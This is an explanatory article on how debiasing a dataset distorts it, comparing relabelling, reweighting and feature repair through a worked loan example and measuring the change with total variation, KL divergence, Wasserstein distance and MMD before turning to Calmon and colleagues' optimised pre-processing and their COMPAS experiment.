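# Data distortion as a cost of debiasing: measuring how far a changed dataset departs from the original

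## What debiasing changes in a dataset, and why the change is a cost

Debiasing a dataset means changing its features, labels or record weights so that models trained on it treat groups of people more equally. This is called pre-processing because it happens before training. Developers can also alter the training method or adjust a finished model's outputs. In *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) consider pre-processing the most flexible of these options, because it does not depend on the learning algorithm used afterwards and because an organisation can make it part of publishing a dataset. The drawback is that the debiased dataset no longer matches the original records. This departure is the distortion, and much of the work on pre-processing concerns how to measure it and keep it small.

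### Records, and why deleting the group column fails

The datasets are tables in which each row describes one person or case. Each row contains a protected attribute S, such as sex or race, on which outcomes should not depend; features X, the inputs a model uses; and a label Y, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. For a lender, X might be a credit score and Y the decision to approve or refuse a loan. The joint distribution P(S, X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of the three, which in a finite table is the share of rows with that combination.

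*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists historical inequality, data collection, labelling and preprocessing, which is also the stage where datasets are debiased, as ways group differences can enter such a table. Whatever their source, a model trained to predict Y from X will reproduce any relation between S and Y that runs through X.

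Deleting S usually fails to remove discrimination because a model can infer the group from other features, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call redundant encodings in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The effect of deletion varies by dataset. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) trained decision trees with and without S and measured the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. On Dutch census data, deleting S cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9 percentage points. On US census income data, the gap barely changed, from 16.5 points with S to 16.7 without. Calmon and colleagues add that deletion may conceal discrimination, since nobody can check outcomes by group once the group column is gone.

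### Three fairness criteria

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive outcomes or predictions in every group. For predictions Ŷ and two groups A and B, this means P(Ŷ=1 | S=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=B). Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also point out that if the true outcome is more common in one group, even a perfect predictor violates parity.

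An alternative criterion, equal opportunity, compares only people whose true label is positive: P(Ŷ=1 | S=A, Y=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=B, Y=1). For example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. A perfect predictor always satisfies this criterion. But because it uses the recorded label as the truth, it cannot detect bias in the labels themselves.

The disparate impact ratio expresses demographic parity as the disadvantaged group's positive rate divided by the other group's. Its usual threshold comes from US employment guidelines adopted in 1978. Under the text published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant,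 and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) adapted the rule to datasets, defining disparate impact as a ratio of 0.8 or less.

The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the guidelines' disparate impact framework is inconsistent with federal employment discrimination law, and the federal personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, though National Law Review describes the plan as a statement of intent that does not change existing law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal is going to the White House for review. Researchers can still use 0.8 as a benchmark whatever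 the outcome.

### One hundred applicants

A small example makes the different kinds of change easier to compare. A lender has 100 applicants, 50 in group A and 50 in group B, and knows only whether each has a high or a low score. Thirty people in group A and 20 in group B have high scores, and the rest have low ones. The lender approves all the high scorers and refuses everyone else.

Group A's approval rate is 60 percent and group B's is 40 percent, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, well under the threshold. The gap is about two standard errors, just enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A model that copies the lender's rule still satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, because it approves everyone with a positive recorded label in both groups.

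The lender never needed to look at S, because the score leaks information about it. Guessing "A" for a high score and "B" for a low one is wrong for about 40 percent of each group, which is better than chance. Feldman and colleagues proved that some rule based on X has disparate impact (a ratio of 0.8 or less) exactly when someone can predict S from X with an average error across the two groups of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that the rule selects. When β is 0.4, this limit is 45 percent, which is above the roughly 40 percent error of guessing from the score.

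### Ways to change the data

Relabelling changes only Y. Kamiran and Calders, who call it massaging, first train a model to rank people by their predicted chance of a positive label. They then switch the highest-ranked refused members of the disadvantaged group to approved, and the lowest-ranked approved members of the other group to refused. The number of switches in each group is the gap in approval rates times the product of the group sizes, divided by the total, which here is 0.2 × 50 × 50 / 100 = 5. Both groups now have 25 approvals, and fewer label changes could not reach parity without changing the total number of approvals. Scores stay the same but no longer determine the label, since five high scorers in A are now labelled refused and five low scorers in B approved. The ranking is meant to pick out borderline cases, but A's 30 high scorers look identical in this table, so the choice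 of five is arbitrary.

Kamiran and Calders themselves describe relabelling as "rather intrusive". Their second method, reweighting, alters no record. It gives each one a weight that depends on its group s and label y:

$$W(s,y)=\frac{P(S=s)\,P(Y=y)}{P(S=s,\,Y=y)}$$

The numerator is the share of the table that this combination would hold if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually holds. Approved members of A and refused members of B get a weight of 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. Refused members of A and approved members of B get 0.25/0.20, or 1.25. Each of the four occupied cells then holds a quarter of the total weight. The link from score to label is unchanged, since every high scorer is still approved. But the make-up of the groups changes. In the reweighted table, half of A has high scores, compared with 60 percent in the original.

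Parity in the training data therefore does not guarantee parity in the model's decisions. A model given only the score will learn the lender's old rule from the reweighted table and keep approving 60 percent of A and 40 percent of B among real applicants.

Kamiran and Calders resample the data for learning algorithms that cannot use weights. With the 100 applicants, they drop five records from each of the two larger cells and duplicate five in each of the two smaller ones. They can pick those records at random or, in a variant they call preferential sampling, pick the ones nearest the border between approval and refusal.

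Another approach changes the features and leaves the labels as they were. Feldman and colleagues shift each group's feature values towards a common distribution while keeping each person's rank within the group. In the example, five members of A go from high to low and five members of B from low to high. Each group then has 25 high and 25 low scores, so the score can't be used to tell the groups apart. There are still 30 approvals against 20 in the labels, a ratio of 0.67, so parity can improve only in the predictions a model makes from the changed scores.

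*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) measures the ratio in the labels of Adult, a US census income dataset, before and after applying several methods. Reweighting raised the ratio from 0.36 to 1, while feature repair left it at 0.36. The paper takes this as a sign that feature repair does little by itself. But feature repair doesn't change the labels, so a ratio computed from them could not have shown its effect.

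The counts below are for the original table and its three altered versions. The choice of distance measure determines which version is closest to the original.

| Group, score, label | Original | Labels flipped | Reweighted | Scores moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high, approved | 30 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| A, high, refused | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, low, approved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A, low, refused | 20 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
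| B, high, approved | 20 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| B, high, refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B, low, approved | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, low, refused | 30 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The remaining family replaces the records with new ones. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) includes two such methods in its comparisons. The first generates fairer synthetic records with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The second blends records from different groups by linear interpolation. A related method, Learned Fair Representations, recodes each person using a small set of prototypes chosen to hide S.

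Replacement can severely distort a dataset. When Oldfield and colleagues applied Learned Fair Representations to Adult, the number of positive labels fell from 11,687 to 4,664. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, it fell from 2,795 to 161. On a German credit dataset, all 1,000 applicants were labeled good risks, so parity was perfect but a model could learn nothing from the labels about who repays.

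### Why the departure counts as a cost

The most familiar drawback of debiasing is the loss of predictive information. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that cannot observe whether an applicant's relatives would help pay the mortgage if the applicant lost their job. If such help is more common in some ethnic groups, then ethnicity helps predict risk. The law forbids the bank to use ethnicity, so a bank that complies will predict risk somewhat less accurately.

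They also calculated the minimum loss of accuracy. For a perfect classifier whose number of approvals stays fixed, the loss is twice the product of the two groups' shares, times the reduction in the gap. For the 100 applicants, that is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or ten percentage points, which matches the ten flipped labels. Real models start out imperfect, and when they score applicants, the least certain decisions can be changed first, so the loss is often smaller. On the US census data, preferential sampling cut a decision tree's gap from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while its accuracy fell from 86.1 to 84.3 percent.

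Other studies find an effect in the same direction, but its size varies. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested pre-processing on synthetic tables generated under differential privacy, a guarantee that limits what the data reveal about any one person. The methods consistently narrowed group disparities but lowered predictive performance, and reweighting lowered it least. *The more the merrier* (2025), on credit scoring, says that feature repair "greatly compromises" any classifier trained on the result, but this is part of its description of the method, not a measured finding. Feldman and colleagues also expect full repair to reduce accuracy, so they offer partial repair.

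All of these losses need careful interpretation. Kamiran and Calders, for instance, scored their models against unaltered labels, so a model lost accuracy when it did not reproduce a discriminatory refusal. Feldman and colleagues remark that lower accuracy may be the desired result where the old accuracy came from discriminatory decisions. How much a method changes the original data is a separate question from whether those data should be preserved.

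A second cost is that the table can misdescribe the people in it. After relabelling, the file records five members of B as having received loans that the lender refused them. After the scores move, ten people's scores are wrong. Reweighting keeps each person's record accurate but distorts how common each kind of person is. False entries may matter little in a file used only to train a model, but some methods also change the records of new applicants. Calmon and colleagues' method does this, so an altered score can affect a decision about a living person. They therefore limit the expected change to every individual record, and can rule out certain changes, such as turning a very low credit score into a very high one.

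The hardest cost to estimate comes from uses nobody planned for. The person who debiases a dataset often hands it to others, who train models on it for their own purposes. An auditor checking whether the lender had treated the groups alike would find 25 approvals in each group of the relabelled file and no sign of a problem. A researcher studying why scores differ between the groups would find no difference in the file with moved scores. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* avoids part of this difficulty by fitting the changes to one known prediction task, but an organisation that publishes a dataset rarely knows all the tasks it will be used for. Calmon and colleagues instead ask that the joint distribution of the changed features and labels stay close to the original, so that a model trained on the new data will not differ much from one trained on the old.

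## The distances used to measure the change

Calmon and colleagues want the changed data to stay close to the original, but they don't fix a measure of closeness and mention KL divergence only as an example. The choice matters because the common measures give different answers about which of the three altered loan tables is closest to the original. In the formulas below, P is the original distribution, Q is the changed one, and z is a cell of the table (one combination of group, score and label).

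### Altered records and total variation

The simplest measure is the number of records with at least one altered entry. Relabelling and moving scores each alter ten of the 100 records. Reweighting alters none, although it changes the weight of all 100. The measure is easy to explain, but a small correction to a score counts as much as a complete rewrite. It also counts changes to individual people that leave the table as a whole the same. If an approved high scorer and a refused low scorer in group A exchange both entries, the count is two, although every cell keeps its total.

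Total variation compares only the cells:

$$TV(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_z |P(z)-Q(z)|$$

Total variation runs from 0 to 1. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, a survey of ten such measures, give two equivalent interpretations. It is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under P and Q, and it is also the smallest share of the table that has to change to turn one distribution into the other. The share of records that an editing method alters is therefore at least as large as the total variation. In each of the three altered tables, four cells differ from the original by 0.05 each, so total variation is 0.10. Someone shown a single record, equally likely to come from the original or the altered table, could name the right table at most 55 percent of the time.

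Total variation can also measure the gap between groups. In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) prove that the lowest average error in guessing a person's group from the features is (1 − TV)/2, where TV compares the two groups' feature distributions. The scores of groups A and B have a total variation of 0.20, which gives the 40 percent error found earlier. A reported total variation therefore needs to come with what it compares and whether it includes the factor of one half, which some authors leave out. Values in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) are twice as large for this reason.

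Total variation adds up the differences in probability between two distributions, regardless of how those differences are spread across the points. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions with a uniform one over ten points. The first puts 0.2 on each of five points, and the second puts 0.6 on one point and 0.1 on each of four others. Both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from the uniform distribution, but the KL divergence from it is 0.69 for the first and 1.08 for the second.

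### KL divergence in both directions

KL divergence is the expected logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z P(z)\,\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A cell where P is zero adds nothing, and a cell where Q is zero but P is not makes the sum infinite. The sum can be read as the average evidence that a record drawn from P gives for P over Q. At 0.020 nats per record, someone who starts with even odds needs about 150 records to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of P. At 0.109 nats, they need about 27.

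For the loan tables, the divergence from original to reweighted is 0.6 ln(0.30/0.25) + 0.4 ln(0.20/0.25), or 0.020. From original to relabelled it is 0.6 ln(0.30/0.25), or 0.109, and moving scores gives the same figure. All three methods shrink the two largest cells by the same amount. Reweighting moves that probability into cells that the original already occupies, and their negative terms offset most of the positive terms. Relabelling and moving scores put it into cells that were empty in the original, which add no negative terms because P is zero there.

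The reverse direction, D(Q‖P), is again 0.020 for reweighting but infinite for the other two. The relabelled table contains five refused applicants with high scores where the original has none, and one such record is enough to show that the data did not come from the original distribution.

Gibbs and Su also cite a lower bound on KL divergence, which is twice the square of total variation. At a total variation of 0.10, the minimum is therefore 0.020. The KL divergence for reweighting is within about two percent of that minimum in both directions, so another change with the same total variation could have only a slightly smaller KL divergence. Total variation alone gives no general upper bound on KL divergence.

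Analysts often avoid infinite values by adding a small count to every cell, but the result then depends on the size of that count. The divergence from relabelled to original is 0.17 with half a record added to every cell of both tables, and 0.53 with a hundredth of a record. Infinite values also make the order of the two distributions matter. Calmon and colleagues write their dissimilarity measure with the changed distribution first. If KL divergence is used in that order, it is infinite when the changed data contain any combination of features and label that the original lacks. In the opposite order, it stays finite when new combinations appear but is infinite if a cell is emptied completely.

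### Wasserstein distance

Neither total variation nor KL divergence takes account of how different two cells are. If a credit score moves from 640 to 641, both treat the new value as simply another cell, just as they would if it moved to 800. Wasserstein distance adds a ground cost c(z, z′), the price of turning a record of type z into one of type z′, and looks for the cheapest way to rearrange the table:

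$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{z,z'}\gamma(z,z')\,c(z,z')$$

Here γ(z, z′) is the share of all records that moves from z to z′. The shares leaving each cell must add up to that cell's share in P, and the shares arriving must add up to its share in Q. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018) describes the result as the minimal effort needed to reconfigure one distribution into the other. A more general version averages the cost raised to a power p and takes the pth root. The figures here use p = 1, while work on repairing features often uses p = 2.

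Suppose that changing a score counts as 1, changing a label counts as 1, and nobody may change group. Relabelling changes a tenth of the records by 1 each, so its distance is 0.10. Moving scores also gives 0.10. The reweighted table has fewer approved high scorers and more refused low scorers in A. Producing it by editing would mean changing both the score and the label of five people in A, and doing the reverse for five in B. Ten people at 2 each give a distance of 0.20.

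Reweighting doesn't change any individual records. The 0.20 measures the smallest hypothetical edits that would produce the same table, not how accurate the records are. Gibbs and Su prove that, on a finite table, Wasserstein distance lies between total variation times the shortest possible move and total variation times the longest. Within each group, those moves have lengths 1 and 2. Reweighting is therefore at the upper limit, and the other two methods are at the lower one.

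For a single numerical feature, Wasserstein distance with p = 1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, which equals the average gap between matching quantiles. This makes it useful when many values change slightly. If a repair raises every score by a tenth of a point and no new score matches an old one, as can happen when scores are recorded to many decimals, Wasserstein distance is a tenth of a point, while total variation is 1, its maximum, and KL divergence is infinite in both directions. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) presents this ability to compare distributions with no values in common as an advantage for samples that arise in practice.

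### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces the cost of a move with a kernel k(z, z′), a function that scores how similar two records are. Its square is

$$MMD^2(P,Q)=E[k(Z,Z')]+E[k(V,V')]-2E[k(Z,V)]$$

where Z and Z′ are independent draws from P, and V and V′ are independent draws from Q. It is large when records resemble others from their own table more than they resemble records from the other table. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define MMD in an equivalent way, as the largest difference between the two distributions' averages over a restricted class of functions that the kernel determines.

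Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that total variation and Wasserstein distance both measure the largest difference in a function's average value between two distributions, taken over a set of allowed functions. Total variation allows any function within fixed bounds, while Wasserstein distance allows functions whose values at any two points differ by no more than the ground cost between those points. KL divergence does not have this form.

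For the loan tables, MMD can use a kernel that gives identical records a similarity of 1, halves it for each difference in score or label, and sets it to zero for people in different groups. The distance is then 0.071 for relabelling, 0.087 for reweighting and 0.071 for moving scores. The three methods rank in the same order as under Wasserstein distance, but with a smaller spread. With a kernel that counts only exact matches, the distance is 0.10 for all three. Since the scale depends on the kernel, MMD values from two studies are comparable only if both use the same one.

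| Measure over group, score and label | Labels flipped | Reweighted | Scores moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records altered, of 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL, original to changed (nats) | 0.109 | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| KL, changed to original (nats) | infinite | 0.020 | infinite |
| Wasserstein, no change of group | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| MMD, no similarity across groups | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.071 |

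Reweighting is the smallest change by KL divergence and the largest by Wasserstein distance. KL divergence penalises combinations that never occurred in the original data, which reweighting cannot create. Wasserstein distance penalises long moves, which reweighting causes by exchanging types of people who differ in both score and label. Someone worried about impossible-looking records has reason to prefer KL divergence, while Wasserstein distance is more useful to someone worried about the mix of people in each group. Reporting only one of these distances in effect determines which method looks better.

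### Which variables to include

The choice of variables matters as much as the choice of formula. Total variation over the full table is 0.10 for all three changes, but each change leaves one pair of variables unchanged, so total variation over that pair is 0.

| Total variation over | Labels flipped | Reweighted | Scores moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group, score and label | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score and label | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
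| Group and label | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Group and score | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Calmon and colleagues measure the distance between the original and changed data over the features and label, leaving out the group, and by this measure reweighting gives a distance of zero. That is correct for a model that sees only the score, but it would mislead a researcher comparing the two groups' scores. A distance of zero over these variables is also easy to reach, which is one reason Calmon and colleagues limit how much each record can change.

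Without the group column, the relabelled file and the file with moved scores are identical. Each contains 45 approved high scorers, 5 refused high scorers, 5 approved low scorers and 45 refused low scorers. No distance computed only from score and label can therefore distinguish them, even though one contains false lending decisions and the other false credit scores.

Moving scores doesn't change the labels, so the distance measured over group and label is zero. A distance of zero would be a sign of failure for a method meant to equalise labels.

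Leaving out a variable can lower total variation or KL divergence but never raise it, so a small distance over a few columns is weak evidence that a file with many columns has changed little. Grouping values has the same effect. If an analyst sorts scores into "high" and "low" before measuring, the distance excludes any change within a band. Calmon and colleagues work with discrete or discretised data, so their distances also depend on the bands. The safest practice is to report the distance over all published columns, and then over the smaller sets that particular users need.

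### How the ground cost drives Wasserstein distance

The equal costs for scores and labels in the loan example were arbitrary. If altering a score has cost a and altering a label has cost b, then moving scores has a distance of 0.10a and relabelling has a distance of 0.10b. As long as group changes are ruled out, reweighting has a distance of 0.10(a + b), the sum of the other two. Someone who thinks a false lending decision is three times as serious as a false score would set b to 3a, making relabelling three times as distant as moving scores.

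Allowing a change of group at a cost of 1 reduces the distance for reweighting from 0.20 to 0.10. The optimal plan then moves five approved high scorers from A to B and five refused low scorers from B to A, and all three methods are equally far from the original. They are also equally far if every change costs 1, however many entries it involves, because Wasserstein distance then equals total variation (*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2025). If group changes are ruled out, however, the distance becomes infinite when a method alters the sizes of the groups, even by one person.

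Distances between numerical values depend on the units. Panaretos and Zemel show that multiplying every value by a constant multiplies the distance by the absolute value of that constant. This is harmless with one feature, but with several, the choice of units determines how much each feature counts. Suppose a file holds income in dollars and a label coded 0 or 1, and the distance between two records is the sum of the absolute differences between their values. Changing an income by $1,000 then adds as much to the distance as flipping 1,000 labels. If the file records income in thousands of dollars, the same change adds only as much as flipping one label. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but it implicitly assumes that a typical difference in income matters as much as a typical difference in age.

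Categories have no natural spacing. If a file codes marital status as 1 for single, 2 for married and 3 for widowed, treating the codes as quantities makes single people twice as far from widowed people as from married ones. A common alternative gives each category its own 0-or-1 column. All categories are then equally far apart, but changing a person's category alters two columns, so a sum of absolute differences counts it twice as much as flipping a binary label. Someone who knows the subject can instead write a table that assigns a penalty to each change, which takes longer but makes the assumptions visible.

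Images make the problem harder. Panaretos and Zemel suggest that sensitivity to the ground geometry helps explain why Wasserstein distances do well in imaging and can match human judgements of similarity. Their explanation applies when two pictures are compared by moving brightness from place to place. When two datasets of pictures are compared, each picture is a single point, and the analyst must still decide how far apart any two pictures are.

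Comparing images pixel by pixel is simple but often misleading. Shifting a portrait slightly to one side changes thousands of pixels but not the person shown, and brightening a large background can add more to the distance than changing the shape of an eye. The usual alternative is to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained neural network produces for each image, which tend to be close together when the content is similar. The distance then depends on the network. If its embeddings don't capture a detail, changing that detail doesn't affect the distance, and if it has learned to associate a group with a background or an occupation, that association does affect it. Two studies that use different networks therefore measure different distances, even if both call the result Wasserstein.

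### Why estimates get worse with more features

So far the 100 applicants have been treated as the whole population. Real datasets are samples, and an analyst often wants to know how far debiasing has shifted the distribution in the population that the sample represents. Random differences between samples add to the real differences, so simple estimates of these distances tend to be too high.

Two separate samples of a continuous feature almost never share a value, so the simple estimate of total variation stays at its maximum however many records there are, even if both samples come from the same population. Sriperumbudur and colleagues therefore conclude that total variation cannot be estimated reliably without assumptions about the distributions. They also describe KL divergence as hard to estimate with many features, and note that one standard estimator can converge arbitrarily slowly.

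Estimating Wasserstein distance may take an enormous number of records. Sriperumbudur and colleagues bound the error at the order of n^(−1/d) for n records in a well-behaved region with d features, where d is more than two. With a single feature, the error falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many records, but at the rate for ten features it takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) contrasts this with ordinary averages, whose error shrinks at the same rate in any number of dimensions. Estimating the distance gets harder as features are added because n points can cover a line closely but leave most of a ten-dimensional space far from any of them.

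Many debiasing datasets are less difficult than this suggests. Panaretos and Zemel report that for discrete data the error generally shrinks as n^(−1/(2p)), whatever the number of features. That is the usual 1/√n for p = 1, but only n^(−1/4) for p = 2, where halving the error takes 16 times as many records. Continuous features may also be closely related, so the data fill only a small part of the space. According to *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport* (2026), the difficulty of comparing two distributions depends on the smaller of their intrinsic dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. A file with 50 strongly correlated columns may behave like one with far fewer.

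For MMD with a bounded kernel, the error shrinks as 1/√n in any dimension, but this advantage is limited because the distance itself can also shrink as features are added. In one test by Sriperumbudur and colleagues, two normal distributions have a variance of 2 in every feature and means one unit apart. Their formula gives a true MMD of 0.29 with one feature, 0.12 with five and 0.02 with ten. With ten features and 250 records in each sample, the simple estimate would be about 0.09 even for two identical distributions. Their simulations also show a large bias for both Wasserstein distance and MMD when there are many features. A wider kernel would help here, and an unbiased MMD estimator exists, but neither makes a very small difference easy to detect.

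### Comparing a distance with sampling noise

A distance of 0.10 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two samples from the same distribution would typically be. A two-sample test makes this comparison. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) describes the permutation version for MMD. The analyst pools the two samples, shuffles the records, divides them again into samples of the original sizes and recalculates the distance. Repeating this many times shows which distances chance alone produces. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the measured distance will exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled distances at most 5 percent of the time, even in small samples.

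*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) explains that a permutation test works for any distance and needs only a random selection of shuffles. The test also gives results a common scale. Squared MMD values are not comparable across kernels, so *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) compares kernels by how often such a test detects a real difference. The main drawback is computing time. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) offers a method that is hundreds of times faster but reduces power by a factor of about √2.

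These tests require the two samples to be independent, but a debiased file is usually an edited copy of the original, with most records in common. Its distance from the original can therefore be smaller than the distance between two independent samples, even when the edits are systematic. A better comparison is to split the original at random into two halves, measure the distance between them, debias one half, and measure again. Repeating this over many splits shows how much distance debiasing adds beyond ordinary sampling variation.

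The loan table shows how large that variation can be. Suppose a lender draws two samples of 100 new applicants, 50 from each group, with high scores and approvals as common as in the original. The two samples will differ on average by approximately 0.08 in total variation, 0.02 nats in KL divergence and 0.16 in Wasserstein distance with no change of group. Total variation will be at least 0.10 about three times in ten. On all three measures, the reweighted table is about as far from the original as one new sample is from another.

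For relabelling and moving scores, whether the change stands out from sampling variation depends on the measure. Their Wasserstein distance of 0.10 is below the sampling average, but their KL divergence of 0.109 is about five times the average. With 10,000 applicants in the same proportions, the sampling averages would be ten times smaller for total variation and Wasserstein distance and a hundred times smaller for KL divergence, so all three changes would stand out clearly. The infinite KL divergence from changed to original stands out at any sample size, because a fresh sample from the lender's original rule would never contain a refused applicant with a high score.

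## Change to individuals and change to the whole dataset

Most of the distances in the previous section compare whole tables. Individual distortion measures how much a single record changes, using a stated penalty for each kind of change. The method of Calmon and colleagues controls both individual distortion and change to the whole dataset, and their experiments show how much the two can differ.

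### The optimisation problem

The method searches for a random mapping. For every combination of group s, features x and label y, the mapping M(x′, y′ | s, x, y) gives the probability that a record's features and label become x′ and y′. The group stays the same. A lender's mapping might leave an approved high scorer in group A alone five times out of six and switch the label to refused the sixth time. The best mapping minimises

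$$\Delta\big(P(X',Y'),\,P(X,Y)\big)$$

subject to two sets of limits:

$$\left|\frac{P(Y'=y\mid S=s_1)}{P(Y'=y\mid S=s_2)}-1\right|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } s_1,s_2,y$$

$$E\big[\delta\big((x,y),(X',Y')\big)\mid S=s,X=x,Y=y\big]\le c_{s,x,y}\quad\text{for all } s,x,y$$

Here Δ is a distance between distributions, such as KL divergence or total variation. The first limit keeps the groups' label rates within a fraction ε of each other. An ε of 0.25 matches the four-fifths threshold, because inverting a ratio of 0.8 gives 1.25. The authors warn that a ratio can be needlessly strict when rates are low, since it treats 1 and 2 percent as being as far apart as 40 and 80 percent. In the second limit, δ measures the distortion from turning one record into another, and c is the maximum expected distortion allowed for a record of that type.

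The problem is convex if Δ is convex, as KL divergence and total variation are. If two mappings both satisfy the limits, tossing a coin for each record to choose between them gives a third mapping. Its expected distortion for each record and its group rates are averages of those of the first two, so it also satisfies the limits. Because Δ is convex, the table it produces is no further from the original than the average of the first two tables' distances. In a convex problem, a mapping that no small adjustment can improve is the best one overall, so a standard solver can find it.

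The vocabulary in this literature is confusing. Calmon and colleagues call the closeness of the two distributions "utility", whereas *Task-tailored Pre-processing* uses that word for a model's low prediction error. *CausalPre* (2025) describes another pre-processing method and uses "statistical distortion" for the KL divergence between the original and processed datasets. On Adult, that divergence is more than 70 percent lower with its method than with one rival. Because the measure covers the dataset as a whole, it cannot be used to tell how much any one row changed.

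### Replacing everyone with a random draw

Calmon and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why individual limits are needed. Suppose we replace each person's features and label with a pair drawn at random from the original table. The new data have the same joint distribution of features and label as the original, so Δ is zero. Every group's pairs come from the same pool, so parity holds as well. But each record is now unrelated to the person it supposedly describes.

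In the loan example, each applicant becomes an approved high scorer or a refused low scorer with equal probability. On average, 50 of the 100 end up with both a false score and a false label. The expected table has 25 people in each of the four occupied cells. Reweighting produces the same table without altering anyone's record. A distance between tables therefore can't distinguish the two methods, even if it includes the group.

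If Wasserstein distance uses the same costs as δ, it can't exceed the average individual distortion, so a small average distortion guarantees a small distance. Individuals can still change a lot when the distance is small. With a cost of 1 for changing a score and 1 for changing a label, the distance here is 0.20, while the random redraw has an average distortion of 1.0 per person. KL divergence can be large even when the average distortion is small, because flipping a single label can make it infinite.

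Resampling values is also a practical technique. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) fits a distribution that meets its fairness constraints and is as close as possible to the original, then overwrites columns with values sampled from it. Even when the two distributions are close, a row's new values can be far from its old ones.

Individual limits prevent the random redraw, but tight ones push the table further from the original. Suppose the lender wants exact parity in the labels and sets the same limit c for every applicant, with the costs just given. The best mapping then depends on c:

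| Limit on expected cost | Best mapping | Total variation over score and label |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | None reaches parity | – |
| 1/6 | Flips the label of one in six approved members of A and one in six refused members of B | 0.10 |
| 1/4 | Flips the same share of labels, and changes the score as well in half of those cases | 0.05 |
| 1/3 | Flips the same share of labels, and always changes the score to match | 0 |

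Changing the score along with the label makes each altered record less accurate, but it keeps scores and labels consistent across the dataset. The dataset's distance from the original therefore falls as the changes to individuals grow.

These figures are expected values, and the result of a single random run will differ somewhat from them. With only 50 people in each group, one run would typically leave a gap in approval rates of about six percentage points, rather than the expected zero. This error shrinks as the dataset grows.

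### Why an average can hide large changes

Calmon and colleagues set a separate limit on distortion for every combination of group, features and label. A single limit on average distortion across the whole dataset would be much weaker. In a file of 10,000 records with an average limit of 0.05, a mapping could change 50 people's records by a distortion of 10 each and leave the rest unchanged. If those 50 people share a rare combination, the changes also add little to total variation, so minimising total variation would do little to prevent them.

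The limit for each type still applies to an average over the random draw. In the NIPS (now NeurIPS) reviews of *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), one reviewer objected that a few people could therefore suffer extreme changes. For instance, a very suitable loan applicant might have their features shifted drastically. With a limit of 0.5, a change with a distortion of 10 can happen to one in twenty people of any type.

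The formulation allows stronger protection. An analyst can rule out a change by making δ infinite for it. Alternatively, the analyst can set δ to 1 for undesirable changes and 0 for all others, so that c limits the probability of an undesirable change. Setting c to zero for some type of person forbids every change to their records for which δ is above zero.

### The COMPAS experiment

Calmon and colleagues first tested the method on about 5,000 records from COMPAS, the reoffending dataset released by the news organisation ProPublica. The features were age and number of prior crimes, each in three categories, and whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. The label was 1 for people who reoffended, so a positive label is unfavourable. The protected attribute combined race and gender, giving four groups. This is stricter than checking race and gender separately, which Calmon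 and colleagues say is the usual legal approach.

| Change to a record | Cost |
|---|---|
| Age or prior crimes moves by one category | 1 |
| Charge changes between felony and misdemeanour | 2 |
| Label changes from reoffended to did not reoffend | 2 |
| Age or prior crimes moves by two categories | 10,000 |
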